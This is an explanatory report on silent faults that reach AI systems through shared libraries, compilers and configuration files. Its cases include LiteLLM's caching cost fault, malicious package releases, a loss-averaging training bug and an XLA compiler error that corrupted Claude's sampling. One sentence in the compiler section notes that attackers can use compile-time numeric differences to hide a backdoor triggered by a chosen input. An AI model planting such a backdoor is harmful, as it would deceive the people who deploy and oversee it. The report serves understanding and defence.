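# Silent changes in AI systems from shared open-source dependencies and workflow files

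## How one library or configuration file reaches many AI systems

Most AI systems depend on open-source software that many other systems also use: libraries for training models, compilers that translate models for particular chips, programs that serve them to users, and small configuration files that control how those programs run. Companies and volunteers maintain this shared code in public and change it constantly. One changed line can alter what many systems learn, output or cost, including systems whose operators have never heard of the file. Often the first sign of such a change is a crash, but a silent change alters results while the program keeps running and reports no error.

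A well-documented example is a July 2026 fault involving prompt caching in LiteLLM, a Python library and gateway that sits between an organisation's applications and the companies that sell access to language models. According to the company, an application can use LiteLLM to reach more than 100 model providers in one common format. The gateway also holds the access keys, enforces budgets and records the cost of each request. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) is the company's own account of the fault.

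A language model keeps no memory between requests, so a coding agent sends the whole conversation again at every turn. To avoid reprocessing the same text, the provider stores the results of processing the beginning of the prompt and reuses them if the next request begins identically. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, tool definitions come first, then the system prompt (standing instructions from the software's developer), then the messages of the conversation. A change at any level invalidates the stored results for that level and everything after it.

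In late May 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, its first model to accept new system instructions in the middle of a conversation, and its coding agent, Claude Code, began to send them. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains that an instruction in that position comes after the stored text and leaves it intact. Older models reject such requests with an error. Claude Code used a model's name to determine what the model could accept, so sessions began to fail for some customers who had given an older model a private alias on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models. One of these customers patched its copy of LiteLLM to move every system message into the system prompt at the top. This stopped the errors, and LiteLLM included the patch in version 1.91.0, released on 4 July.

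Claude Code sent a new instruction about every three turns, and each one now changed the top of the prompt, so Bedrock had to process the conversation again. For the customers who reported the problem, cache hit rates in running sessions fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending rose two- to threefold. Cache prices make that increase plausible. Reading a stored token (a word or piece of a word) costs 0.1 times the base price, and storing one for five minutes costs 1.25 times. If *h* is the share of input tokens that come from the cache, and the provider stores all the rest, the average input token costs 0.1*h* + 1.25(1 − *h*) times the base price. That is 0.215 at a hit rate of 90%, 0.73 at 45% and 0.96 at 25%, so the average price rises to roughly 3.4 to 4.5 times its earlier level. The total bill should rise by less because it includes the model's output, whose price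 does not depend on caching.

This fault changed cost but, in LiteLLM's own judgement, did not affect correctness. Requests kept succeeding, and Wang and colleagues report that answers remained correct throughout. Anthropic states that a response is the same with or without caching, which partly supports this. But the patch also moved instructions from the middle of a conversation to its beginning, which changes the text the model reads, and the incident report describes no comparison of answers before and after.

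LiteLLM's tests missed the fault because its engineers had sent only single requests, which have no earlier conversation to lose from the cache. Those tests confirmed that the original error had disappeared. The human reviewer saw a small compatibility fix with passing tests, and the AI review tools flagged no problems either. The company's monitoring did not count cache reads. A customer noticed the bill on 6 July and reported it two days later, and LiteLLM released a repair on 10 July.

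Some faults cause obvious errors. In February 2026, according to LiteLLM (2026), a change meant to fix one provider passed an empty setting to vLLM, a popular program for serving models. For about three hours, vLLM rejected every request for embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Silent faults are harder to count because somebody has to notice them first. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) found 77 reproducible ones among 1,168 problem reports for Keras and TensorFlow, two libraries for building neural networks. According to *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), no universal test would catch every silent bug, because a wrong output and a wrong gradient (the quantity that steers each training step) require different checks.

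### From source code to user

The gateway is the last of several layers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) groups the software into data acquisition, training, inference (running the finished model) and the infrastructure they share. Slightly finer divisions make it easier to follow a single model to its users.

In the first stage, data loading, programs collect, clean and order the training text. Changing one line in how such a program routes documents, or how often it retries a failed download, can change what ends up in the dataset even when the sources and the training code stay the same. Data engineers usually maintain this code, and they will notice a missing file sooner than a change in the mix of documents.

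The training library, such as PyTorch, then measures the error in the model's predictions and calculates how to adjust the model. Changing one line of this code can alter the size or direction of every adjustment, or a default value that the user never set. The library's maintainers review the code, but the researchers who use it mostly check that the error is falling, which can happen even when the calculation is wrong. El aoun, Tidjon and colleagues (2022) found in *An Empirical Study of Library Usage and Dependency in Deep Learning Frameworks* that 45.85% of the projects they studied used at least two such libraries, so teams often inherit changes from more than one group of maintainers.

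A compiler beneath the library translates the model's mathematics into instructions for a particular chip. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of a long addition affects the last digits of the sum, and a compiler may reorder additions to gain speed. A changed line in the compiler's code can shift the rounding or, worse, produce a plainly wrong number. Few people outside a small group of compiler and hardware specialists read this code, and everyone else sees only whether the model got faster.

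Training produces weights, the learned numbers that make up the model together with the code that runs them. Nobody can review weights by reading them, so evaluation teams test what the model does. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can confirm that two copies are identical, but it cannot show how the file was produced. Repeating the training would not reveal this either, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out.

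A model's weights are distributed with small configuration files that specify, for example, how to split text into tokens and which settings to use when generating an answer. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) describes an edit to an image generator on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The edit added one setting, `clip_sample=False`, to make the model compatible with a different sampling method. Such an edit can change the images a model produces without changing its weights, and often only the owner of the model's page looks at it.

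A serving engine such as vLLM loads the model's weights and configuration and answers requests. Its operators may first have quantized the model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. This can measurably reduce accuracy on tasks that need exact arithmetic, and the smaller version commonly keeps the old name. The engine's choice of calculation routines can also change numerical results. Operations staff monitor this layer closely, but they look at speed and failed requests. A changed line at the gateway can alter the text of a request or which model receives it, but platform teams there monitor keys, budgets and errors.

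Cesarano and Monperrus describe the result of this division of attention. Suppose an application that looks up documents before answering starts to give worse answers. In the same two weeks, one team rebuilt the document index, another tightened a content filter, and a third edited the system prompt. Speed and error rates are normal. Unless the system recorded which version of each part produced each answer, the operators cannot tell which change caused the decline, and may learn of it only from complaints.

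### Packages, tags and workflow files

A dependency is a software package that another program needs in order to run. For example, an application that imports LiteLLM depends on it. A program can use a company's service without depending on that company's software package. LiteLLM lets users call models from the company Mistral, but it contacts Mistral's servers directly and never loads Mistral's Python package, so the malicious version of that package that attackers published in May 2026 did not reach LiteLLM.

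A transitive dependency is one that another dependency pulls in. HeroDevs' *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* recounts that the engineers who discovered a malicious LiteLLM release in March 2026 had never chosen to install LiteLLM. They were testing a plug-in for the code editor Cursor, and the plug-in required it. The longest dependency chain that *PyPitfall* (2025) reports has 23 levels and 117 dependencies.

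These packages come from a package registry, a public store that anyone can install from by name. Python's registry is PyPI, and the command `pip install litellm` installs LiteLLM from it, along with the packages LiteLLM depends on. A program that uses LiteLLM specifies which versions it accepts. For example, `litellm==1.80.0` allows only version 1.80.0, while `litellm>=1.80` also allows every later version.

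Version numbers don't reliably make the looser form safe. Under semantic versioning, the usual convention, maintainers change the first number when a release is incompatible with earlier ones, and only the second or third when it is compatible. LiteLLM's July fault nevertheless arrived in a release with a new second number. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 97 studies and concluded that maintainers systematically violate the convention. It also found that transitive dependencies cause more of the breakage that users suffer than any other single source.

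A lockfile records the exact version of every package in an installation, including transitive ones, so that the next installation uses the same versions. The Python tool uv writes a lockfile called `uv.lock`. Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version, commit (a saved state of the source code) or file hash.

Some version labels, such as "latest" or "v1", are mutable tags, which their owner can later point at different code. In March 2026, attackers who had broken into Trivy, an open-source security scanner, moved its version tags to malicious code, according to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. Anyone who then requested a version by its tag could receive the malicious code instead.

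A workflow file is a configuration file that tells an automated service how to test, build and publish software. It is often written in a plain-text format called YAML. It might tell the service to run the tests, scan the code for weaknesses and upload the package to PyPI whenever a maintainer marks a release. LiteLLM's workflow ran the scanner Trivy, which LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names as the suspected origin of the March compromise.

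Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference system from 48 open-source projects with documented production use. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which bring in 11,508 transitive packages. The whole system contains about 392 million lines of code, with nearly four lines in dependencies for every line in the projects themselves. A given company may not run all 48 projects, so the total describes a plausible full stack rather than a typical one. It also excludes graphics-chip drivers and the transitive dependencies of C and C++ components.

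A few packages are shared far more widely than the rest. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) mapped 13,486 packages related to language models and found that most dependency trees contained fewer than five packages, while the five most connected packages had an average of 1,207 dependents each. Hugging Face's `transformers`, a library for loading and running models, affects more than 1,300 other packages directly or indirectly. A fault in one of these widely used packages could therefore spread much further than a fault in a randomly chosen one, which would probably affect few others.

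### Three routes by which a change spreads

In an automatic upgrade, the installer picks the newest version that the declared range allows. The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 give an unusually good measure of how far such upgrades reach, because they were on PyPI for only 46 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found that 2,054 of the 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM, or 88%, accepted the malicious versions. Of those, 1,388 set a minimum version and no maximum. PyPI recorded 46,996 downloads of the two releases in those 46 minutes. This is not a count of victims, because automated systems install the same package repeatedly. The same caution applies to the figure of over 95 million downloads a month that *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* gives for LiteLLM as a whole. Accidental faults spread in the same way, and a range such as `litellm>=1.80` would also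 have let in the July fault.

Rebuilding a system can also change it, even when the operator has edited nothing. Many teams package their software as a container image, which bundles a program with the libraries and system files it needs, and start from a base image that someone else maintains. If the build instructions name that base by a mutable tag, which can later point to a different image, next week's build may contain different code from this week's. NVIDIA publishes base images that are used for both training and deployment, and Cesarano and Monperrus observe that one patch to such an image changes both environments at once.

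A shared file can also change a system without a rebuild. In January 2026 an edit added a badly formatted entry to the list of model prices on the main branch of LiteLLM's source code, the current shared copy. LiteLLM reports that the software silently fell back to an older local list, and that users of older package versions, who had not upgraded anything, lost cost tracking for newer models until a maintainer reversed the edit about 20 minutes later.

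When a changed library affects a model through retraining, the effect is slower but lasts longer, because restoring the old library does not restore the old model. Scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, changed a default in its support vector classifier, a method that labels new examples by their similarity to old ones. The usual similarity between two examples *x* and *y* is exp(−γ‖*x* − *y*‖²), where γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The default γ was 1 divided by the number of input features until version 0.22, which also divided it by the variance of the data. If the variance is 100, the same script on the same data now trains with a γ one hundred times smaller and may draw quite different boundaries between categories. If the variance is 1, γ stays the same, so a test on standardised data would pass. Earlier releases displayed a warning about the change,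 but a team that skipped those releases would not have seen it.

A system with every component pinned is not affected by the first two routes, because neither a new release nor a moved tag changes what it installs. But an application's operator cannot pin a hosted model if the provider updates it behind an unchanged address, a problem that *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) examines. A library's lockfile also does not protect people who install the library. If the library's published requirements specify `litellm>=1.0`, a fresh install gets a recent LiteLLM, whatever the author's lockfile contains.

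Pinning a version also preserves its bugs. A gateway pinned to LiteLLM 1.91.1 would have kept overspending after the fix came out in 1.91.2, until someone changed the pin. Chen and colleagues note that users often keep outdated versions in production. A pinned training environment keeps its old defaults when a model is retrained, but a pinned serving engine will still load new weights that another team trained with a changed library.

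### Accidents, stolen credentials and altered behaviour

Mistakes and attacks spread by the same routes, but the evidence for them differs. For mistakes, the best sources are the maintainers' reports, which can name the faulty line, the affected versions and the repair, and often include a test that fails on the old code. These reports cover only the faults that somebody noticed. LiteLLM's customers could check their bills, but no similar record shows that a model learned slightly less well than it should have.

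Attacks that steal credentials leave traces outside the model. Investigators can examine the malicious file, the address to which it sent passwords and keys, and the registry's download logs. This evidence can establish that an attacker got altered code onto many machines, but not that any model gave different answers. The March 2026 malware targeted passwords and keys, and FutureSearch explains that the theft came to light quickly because a bug made the malware keep starting new copies of itself until the machine ran out of memory.

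For attacks that alter what a model learns or outputs, the published evidence comes mostly from laboratory demonstrations, in which researchers plant the change themselves and measure the effect. These demonstrations can show that an attack works under stated conditions, but not how often anyone has tried it. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance, because someone able to publish a package that steals keys could probably also publish one that changes a calculation, which would not require suspicious network traffic.

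## A loss-averaging error in shared training libraries

In October 2024 Hugging Face corrected a mistake in how its `transformers` library averaged a model's errors during training. Training runs with the faulty code finished normally, and their reported error fell as developers expected. But the code gave some training data too much weight and some too little, by an amount that depended on a setting meant only to save memory. Several other training libraries contained the same mistake, and at least two still had it in April 2026.

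### How training averages errors

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. For each token, the training program calculates a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 4 to about 2%. The program averages these losses over a batch of texts and calculates the gradient, which shows how the average would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average.

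When a large batch doesn't fit in a graphics chip's memory, gradient accumulation processes it in smaller pieces, adds up their gradients and changes the weights only after the last piece. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* gives an example in which four pieces of eight texts each replace one batch of 32. Apart from rounding, the result should be the same as processing all 32 texts at once.

Suppose the program divides a batch into *G* pieces. Let *L*ᵢ be the sum of the losses in piece *i*, and *n*ᵢ the number of tokens that contribute to it. This number leaves out padding, the filler that makes texts in a piece equally long, and often the user's prompt too. The correct average loss is

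Σ*L*ᵢ / Σ*n*ᵢ

but the faulty code averaged each piece separately and then took the average of those averages:

(1/*G*) Σ(*L*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ)

If one piece has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 2 and another has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4, the summed losses are 200 and 40, and the correct average is 240/110, or about 2.18. The faulty average is (2 + 4)/2, or 3.0. The correct calculation gives every token a weight of 1/110, while the faulty one gives each token in the long piece a weight of 1/200 and each token in the short piece 1/20, which is ten times as much. The gradients have the same weights as the losses, so the model learns too much from the short piece.

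The formulas agree when all pieces have the same number of tokens. If the lengths differ, the faulty loss minus the correct loss equals −Cov(*n*, *ℓ*)/*n̄*, where *n* is the number of tokens in a piece, *n̄* is its average across pieces, and *ℓ* is the mean loss of a piece. Cov is the covariance, which measures whether longer pieces tend to have higher losses. In the example, the difference is 45/55, or 0.82. The reported loss can therefore be correct when length and loss are uncorrelated, even though the gradients still have the wrong weights.

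*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traces the mistake to code for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Pretraining programs usually pack texts end to end into blocks of equal length, so both formulas give the same answer, which helps explain how the mistake lasted so long. In fine-tuning, where developers train the model further on examples of a particular task, prompts and answers vary in length, so the mistake affects almost every step. It can also occur without gradient accumulation, if several graphics chips each average the loss over their own share of a batch.

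### How developers found the fault

Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) publicised the problem on 15 October. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, credits a developer named Zhaofeng with first noticing it in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. Marie had trained small models with the same random seed, once with batches of 32 texts and once with each batch split into 32 pieces of one text each. Splitting the batches gave much worse results.

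The error was often much harder to notice than that. In the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a user building an image captioner reported first-step losses of 4.0953 and 4.0978 for two settings that should have been equivalent, a gap of 0.06% that is easy to attribute to rounding.

Researchers had found that the larger gaps remained when they added up the gradients at higher precision, which counted against the popular explanation that rounding caused these gaps too. Unsloth then removed the division by the token count, and the loss curves for every piece size coincided, which showed that the fault was in the denominator.

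To test whether the mistake changed the trained model as well as the reported loss, Unsloth trained a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a model) with different piece sizes and compared the results with full-batch training. The distance between the two sets of weights (the square root of the summed squared differences) grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of pieces increased. Rounding alone accounted for about 0.0068. Unsloth also claims that its fix cut the error more than tenfold, which is hard to reconcile with that rounding figure. The distance between the weights does not show which model gives better answers.

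Two of Unsloth's other claims are too broad. It said the fault affected everyone's training, including pretraining, but runs that pack texts into equal blocks would not have been affected. It also offered a proof that the faulty loss is always higher than the correct one. The proof assumes that every piece has the same summed loss, which gives shorter pieces a higher mean loss. If the two mean losses in the example above were swapped, the faulty average would still be 3.0, below the correct average of 3.82.

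### Repairing the count

According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), the fault came from the default loss function that `transformers` supplies with each model. The library's `Trainer`, which runs training for the user, relied on these defaults for convenience. Each default function averaged the loss over only the tokens in the piece of the batch it received. The new code adds up the losses in each piece and divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch.

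This requires the program to know the total before it processes the first piece. In *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), a Hugging Face engineer describes the solution, which is to load all the pieces in advance and count their tokens. When he tested this on a model with 135 million weights, the losses from two pieces of four texts matched those from a batch of eight to about five decimal places. With several graphics chips, each chip also needs the others' token counts, and collecting them takes extra time. He found the results very close without that step and left the choice to users.

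Hugging Face says it shipped a fix in less than 24 hours. The release notes in *pypi transformers 4.46.0* list three code changes under "Gradient accumulation bugfix", among well over a hundred others. Anyone who upgraded without reading that far got a different, though this time more faithful, model from an unchanged training script.

The first repair needed further corrections. In *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of version 4.46.1 reported that the loss was still much larger with gradient accumulation than without it. SemanticDiff's *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* records another correction, from late May 2026. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, so it never predicts the first token of a text. The trainer had still included that token in the denominator. In a run that trains on every token, this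 makes the loss 0.1% too small for texts of 1,000 tokens and 10% too small for texts of ten. This error is milder than the original one because it doesn't change the relative weights of tokens within a batch. The same change added unit tests for the count, about 19 months after the first repair.

### What the mistake cost

The developers of Tülu 3, a family of openly published language models, noticed the fault because models they had fine-tuned with their own software performed worse than models from other set-ups, including ones that used Google's TPU chips. *Tulu 3* (2024) attributes the gap largely to the averaging in `transformers`. The developers switched to summing the loss without dividing it, which gives every token equal weight. Because this makes the size of each update depend on the number of tokens, they first tested several learning rates (the setting that scales each update).

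The best measurement comes from Limozin and colleagues, who found the same mistake in the training libraries OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory and in early versions of a third, verl. Verl's maintainers fixed it in November 2025. OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had it when Limozin and colleagues published in April 2026, although they had sent OpenRLHF a fix. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight mathematics model on about 46,000 worked solutions, three times for each version of the code. Correcting only the averaging in OpenRLHF raised the average score on six tests from 48.3 to 49.1. Scores varied by about that much between runs, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain. The correction had a clearer effect on the training loss, which varied much less from step to step afterward.

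The same experiments revealed a more damaging fault in DeepSpeed, a library that helps train large models with limited memory. Since September 2024, some configurations that kept part of the calculation in the computer's main memory had copied only the gradient from the first piece of each batch. When a batch was split into four pieces, the model learned nothing from the other three. Correcting this fault alone raised the average score from 48.3 to 53.4, and correcting both faults raised it to 54.0. An independent implementation in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, scored 53.8. This close match is good evidence that the two faults explain nearly all of the gap.

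These faults also distorted published research. Several groups had proposed methods that mix imitation of worked solutions with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They reported that their methods beat the usual practice of imitation training followed by reinforcement learning. But they trained their own methods with verl, while several of them compared the results with scores from imitation training done with the faulty software. When Limozin and colleagues repeated the usual practice with correct code, it averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, against 53.2 for the best of the published methods.

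Software faults do not explain all of that difference. In the study that reported the 53.2 result, the comparison was weak mainly because the researchers chose a much lower learning rate. The study's method still did better on tests outside mathematics, scoring 62.5 against 59.9. But several papers took their comparison scores from earlier work, so one faulty training set-up could affect research groups that never ran it.

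### Repeated random numbers in data loading

Two libraries can each work as designed and still produce a silent error together, as a fault in data loading shows. Developers who train image models often use augmentation, which alters each picture at random, for instance by cropping or flipping it, so that the model sees more variety. PyTorch can prepare pictures in several worker processes at once, and many developers generate the random choices with NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work.

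On many systems PyTorch created these workers by fork, which copies a running process and its memory. The copy included the state of NumPy's random number generator, which determines the numbers it will produce next, so each worker produced the same sequence. In Tanel Pärnamaa's 2021 demonstration, which PyCoder's Weekly carried, four workers returned identical numbers. In a real run, four different pictures would get the same "random" crop. A user in the PyTorch forum thread *Random seed is reset inside DataLoader?* pointed out that the sequence also restarted on every pass through the data, because each pass created new workers from the same parent process.

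According to *the quest for prng*, a reply to Pärnamaa's post, he then analysed thousands of public repositories that defined their own PyTorch datasets and concluded that the vast majority had the same fault. His survey excluded projects that used only ready-made datasets, so the result does not give a share of all PyTorch projects. Finding the pattern in a program's code also does not show how much accuracy its models lost. When the data is shuffled, the repeated choices are applied to different pictures in each pass, so some variety remains.

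Developers disagreed about whether this was a bug. After reporting it to PyTorch, the forum user thought it was a well-documented "gotcha" and more NumPy's fault than PyTorch's. *The quest for prng* defends it as a feature. The fix was a short function that gave each worker its own seed, but users had to know they needed it. PyTorch later changed the default so that every worker starts NumPy from a different seed. A project that upgrades PyTorch therefore gets different augmentations from the same script.

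### How often such faults escape tests

A tester can check for the averaging fault by training on the same batch whole and in pieces and comparing the results. The texts need to differ in length, because the faulty code passes this test when they are equally long. The tester also has to know which average the developer wanted, because the faulty formula is not wrong in every setting. With one text per piece, it gives every text equal weight, which some developers choose deliberately. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes two runs that differ only in this choice, one of which drifts towards concise answers while the other learns to ramble.

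Most studies of silent faults start from public bug reports, which leave out faults that a library's own tests caught. These studies therefore can't show what share of faults escapes testing. *TTrace* (2025) suggests that engineers resolve most silent faults during development, though it doesn't measure this.

Among the 77 silent bugs in the older study of Keras and TensorFlow, the most common kind was a wrong calculation, at 29.9%. One of the bugs closely resembled the `transformers` fault. When Keras reported the average loss, it gave a smaller final batch the same weight as a full one. A batch of two examples with a mean loss of 10 and a batch of one example with a loss of 9 therefore produced an average of 9.5 instead of 9.67. This affected the reported loss but not the training. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* also surveyed 103 developers, of whom 72.8% considered silent bugs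 more problematic than ordinary ones. In *Demystifying Dependency Bugs in Deep Learning Stack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined 446 faults that came from choosing, using or maintaining dependencies. Most of those with symptoms specific to deep learning led to crashes, but in 50.9% of all cases the cause and the symptom were in different dependencies, so even a visible failure often pointed to the wrong package.

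*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines silently wrong results from `torch.compile`, PyTorch's own compiler. These made up 19.2% of PyTorch's high-priority bug reports over a year, almost as many as crashes. The researchers collected 116 confirmed cases and ran five specialised testing tools on a benchmark of such bugs, of which the tools together detected 33.8%. The tools found none of the bugs that arose when the compiler first recorded a model's sequence of operations, because they did not generate the kinds of programs that trigger those bugs.

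So about two thirds of these known bugs escaped five tools built to find compiler errors. This is the closest figure to an escape rate in this literature, but it covers only one compiler and bugs that had already reached users, which may be harder to catch than most. Li and colleagues also left out behaviour that PyTorch's developers considered intended, which would have excluded something like the repeated random numbers.

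Other searches have found new cases. *TTrace* reproduced 11 known silent bugs in two NVIDIA libraries for training large models across many chips, then found three more in the libraries' latest stable releases. *Ekka* (2026) collected 90 silent errors from the serving engines vLLM and SGLang, 20 of them still unresolved. Its diagnostic tool also found four new errors, which the developers confirmed.

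Where a fault lies also determines which tests can detect it. *torchtest2* (2026) describes a tool that checks a PyTorch model before training begins, and reports that such a tool could detect only six of 27 real silent bugs from two earlier collections. The other 21 were mostly in the code around the model, such as the training loop, the compiler and the random seeds of the data loader.

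## A compiler error that corrupted Claude's answers

A compiler can corrupt a model's answers without changing its weights. This happened to Anthropic's Claude models in August 2025, after the company rewrote the code that chooses each next token and the new code triggered an error in XLA, a compiler developed mainly at Google. The main source is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which also describes two unrelated faults from the same weeks.

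### Three faults in one month

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics chips and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The routing fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. The misconfiguration on TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai greeting might appear in the middle of an English answer.

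| Fault | Began (2025) | Models | Share of requests | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) | Fix on 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
| Misconfiguration | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | No figure | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler error | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and some of Sonnet 4 | No figure | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3, no date for Sonnet 4 |

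On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers caused the routing fault to send more of them to the wrong servers. About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the fault affected some users much more than others. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect those platforms. Anthropic does not report what share of requests the compiler error affected, so outsiders cannot estimate how many bad answers it produced.

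### How a language model picks a token

At each step a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 or more. The program converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the program takes the most probable token. Otherwise, it draws one at random according to the probabilities.

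Most tokens in the vocabulary make no sense at any given point in an answer. Each unsuitable token has a tiny probability, but a long answer involves so many draws that one would eventually be picked, so programs usually discard the unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k selection keeps the *k* most probable tokens, such as the top 40. Top-p sampling, which Anthropic uses, adds tokens from most to least probable until their probabilities reach a combined threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. A top-k operation can quickly supply the most probable tokens in the order that top-p sampling needs.

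Suppose a model is given "The capital of France is" and assigns "Paris" a probability of 92%, "the" 4%, "a" 2% and all other tokens together 2%. Discarding the least likely tokens hardly changes these numbers. But if the selection step wrongly discards "Paris", the remaining tokens share all the probability, and "the" rises from 4% to 50%. The model calculated the original probabilities correctly, and the resulting sentence may still be grammatical.

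### What a compiler does to a model

XLA receives a model as a series of operations on large tables of numbers, such as multiplying two tables or finding the largest entry in each row. Much of the compiler's work is avoiding reads and writes to the chip's main memory, which are slow compared with the calculations. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's version for TPUs does this. The compiler merges several operations into one block and cuts the tables into tiles that fit in a small, fast memory. Each tile passes through the whole block before the chip writes the result back. The compiler also replaces some formulas with equivalents that need less computation. The best arrangement depends on the size of the tables, so the same model can run different instructions depending on how many requests it processes together.

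How coarsely a computer rounds depends on its number format. The bfloat16 format, which uses 16 bits per number, is common in machine learning because it saves memory and time. The next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078125, and numbers between the two that are closer to 1 are rounded to 1. PyTorch's precision tutorial shows that even the exact midpoint, 1.00390625, becomes 1.0. Both 1.001 and 1.003 therefore become 1.0, and the information about which was larger is lost. The usual 32-bit format stores them as different numbers. According to Google Cloud's *Improve your model's performance with bfloat16*, XLA automatically inserts conversions between the two formats, so a developer may not know where in the program they happen.

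Reordering an addition has a larger effect in a format this coarse. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 in bfloat16, the sum rounds back to 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives about 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078125. A compiler that reorders an addition, or keeps an intermediate result in 32 bits, can therefore change a model's numbers without making a mistake. The differences are usually too small to notice. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can decide which one the model writes, and every later token depends on that choice. Attackers can also exploit differences between the original and the compiled program to hide a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger.

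### The workaround and its removal

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that Claude occasionally dropped the most probable token when running on TPUs at temperature zero. Their program calculated probabilities in bfloat16, but the part of the TPU that handles such operations works in 32 bits. The XLA compiler can save time by leaving some numbers in 32 bits, which the `xla_allow_excess_precision` setting permits by default. So operations that should have identified the same most probable token were running at different precisions.

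Anthropic's account does not describe each comparison, but the two values above show how a token could disappear. Suppose one operation finds the highest score at 32 bits, 1.003, and another keeps only tokens that reach that score. If the second operation uses scores rounded to 16 bits, both tokens have 1.0 and it drops them both. Using 16 bits in both operations would have kept both tokens, and using 32 bits in both would have kept only the one with the higher score.

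Cano and colleagues found a similar effect in a program that measures rounding error by rounding a number to 16 bits and subtracting the result from the original. For 1.003 rounded to bfloat16, the answer should be 0.003. XLA skipped the rounding and subtracted the number from itself, so all 131,072 results in their example were zero. Anthropic describes such behaviour as expected under the default setting. That describes the compiler fairly, but a developer who explicitly asked for the rounding would reasonably call it a fault.

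Anthropic added a workaround for the dropped token. In August 2025 its engineers traced the problem to the difference in precision and then deployed a rewritten selection step (on 25 August according to the company's summary, or 26 August according to its detailed account). They removed the workaround because they believed the rewrite had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate error in approximate top-k, the operation that finds the most probable tokens.

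### How approximate top-k went wrong

Chern, Hechtman and colleagues at Google designed this operation to find the database entries that best match a query (*TPU-KNN*, 2022). TPUs multiply tables of numbers very quickly but compare individual numbers much more slowly. When each entry consists of 128 numbers, a TPU v4 can run only about four simple instructions per score before those instructions, rather than the multiplications, limit its speed. Chern and colleagues concluded that selecting the exact best matches could not run efficiently within that limit.

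The approximate version divides the list into *L* bins, keeps the highest score in each bin and then sorts those winners. If two of the true top *k* items fall into the same bin, it loses the lower one. When items land in bins at random, the expected share of the top *k* that do not share a bin with one another is

((*L* − 1)/*L*)ᵏ⁻¹

The usual target is 95%, the default in JAX, a Python library from Google for writing such programs. For the top 10 items, that requires at least 176 bins. The best item is always kept. The second-best has a 1 in 176 chance of sharing a bin with the best and being dropped, and the tenth-best has about a 5% chance of being dropped. When the operation works as designed, the tokens dropped are mostly ones that a language model would rarely have chosen.

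The compiler error sometimes made the operation return completely wrong results, and even the most probable token could be lost. According to Anthropic, this happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). It also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A small test program that reproduced the error on TPUs gave correct results on ordinary processors. According to TensorFlow's documentation for *tf.math.approx_max_k*, the operation is optimised only on TPUs, so other hardware probably avoided the faulty code.

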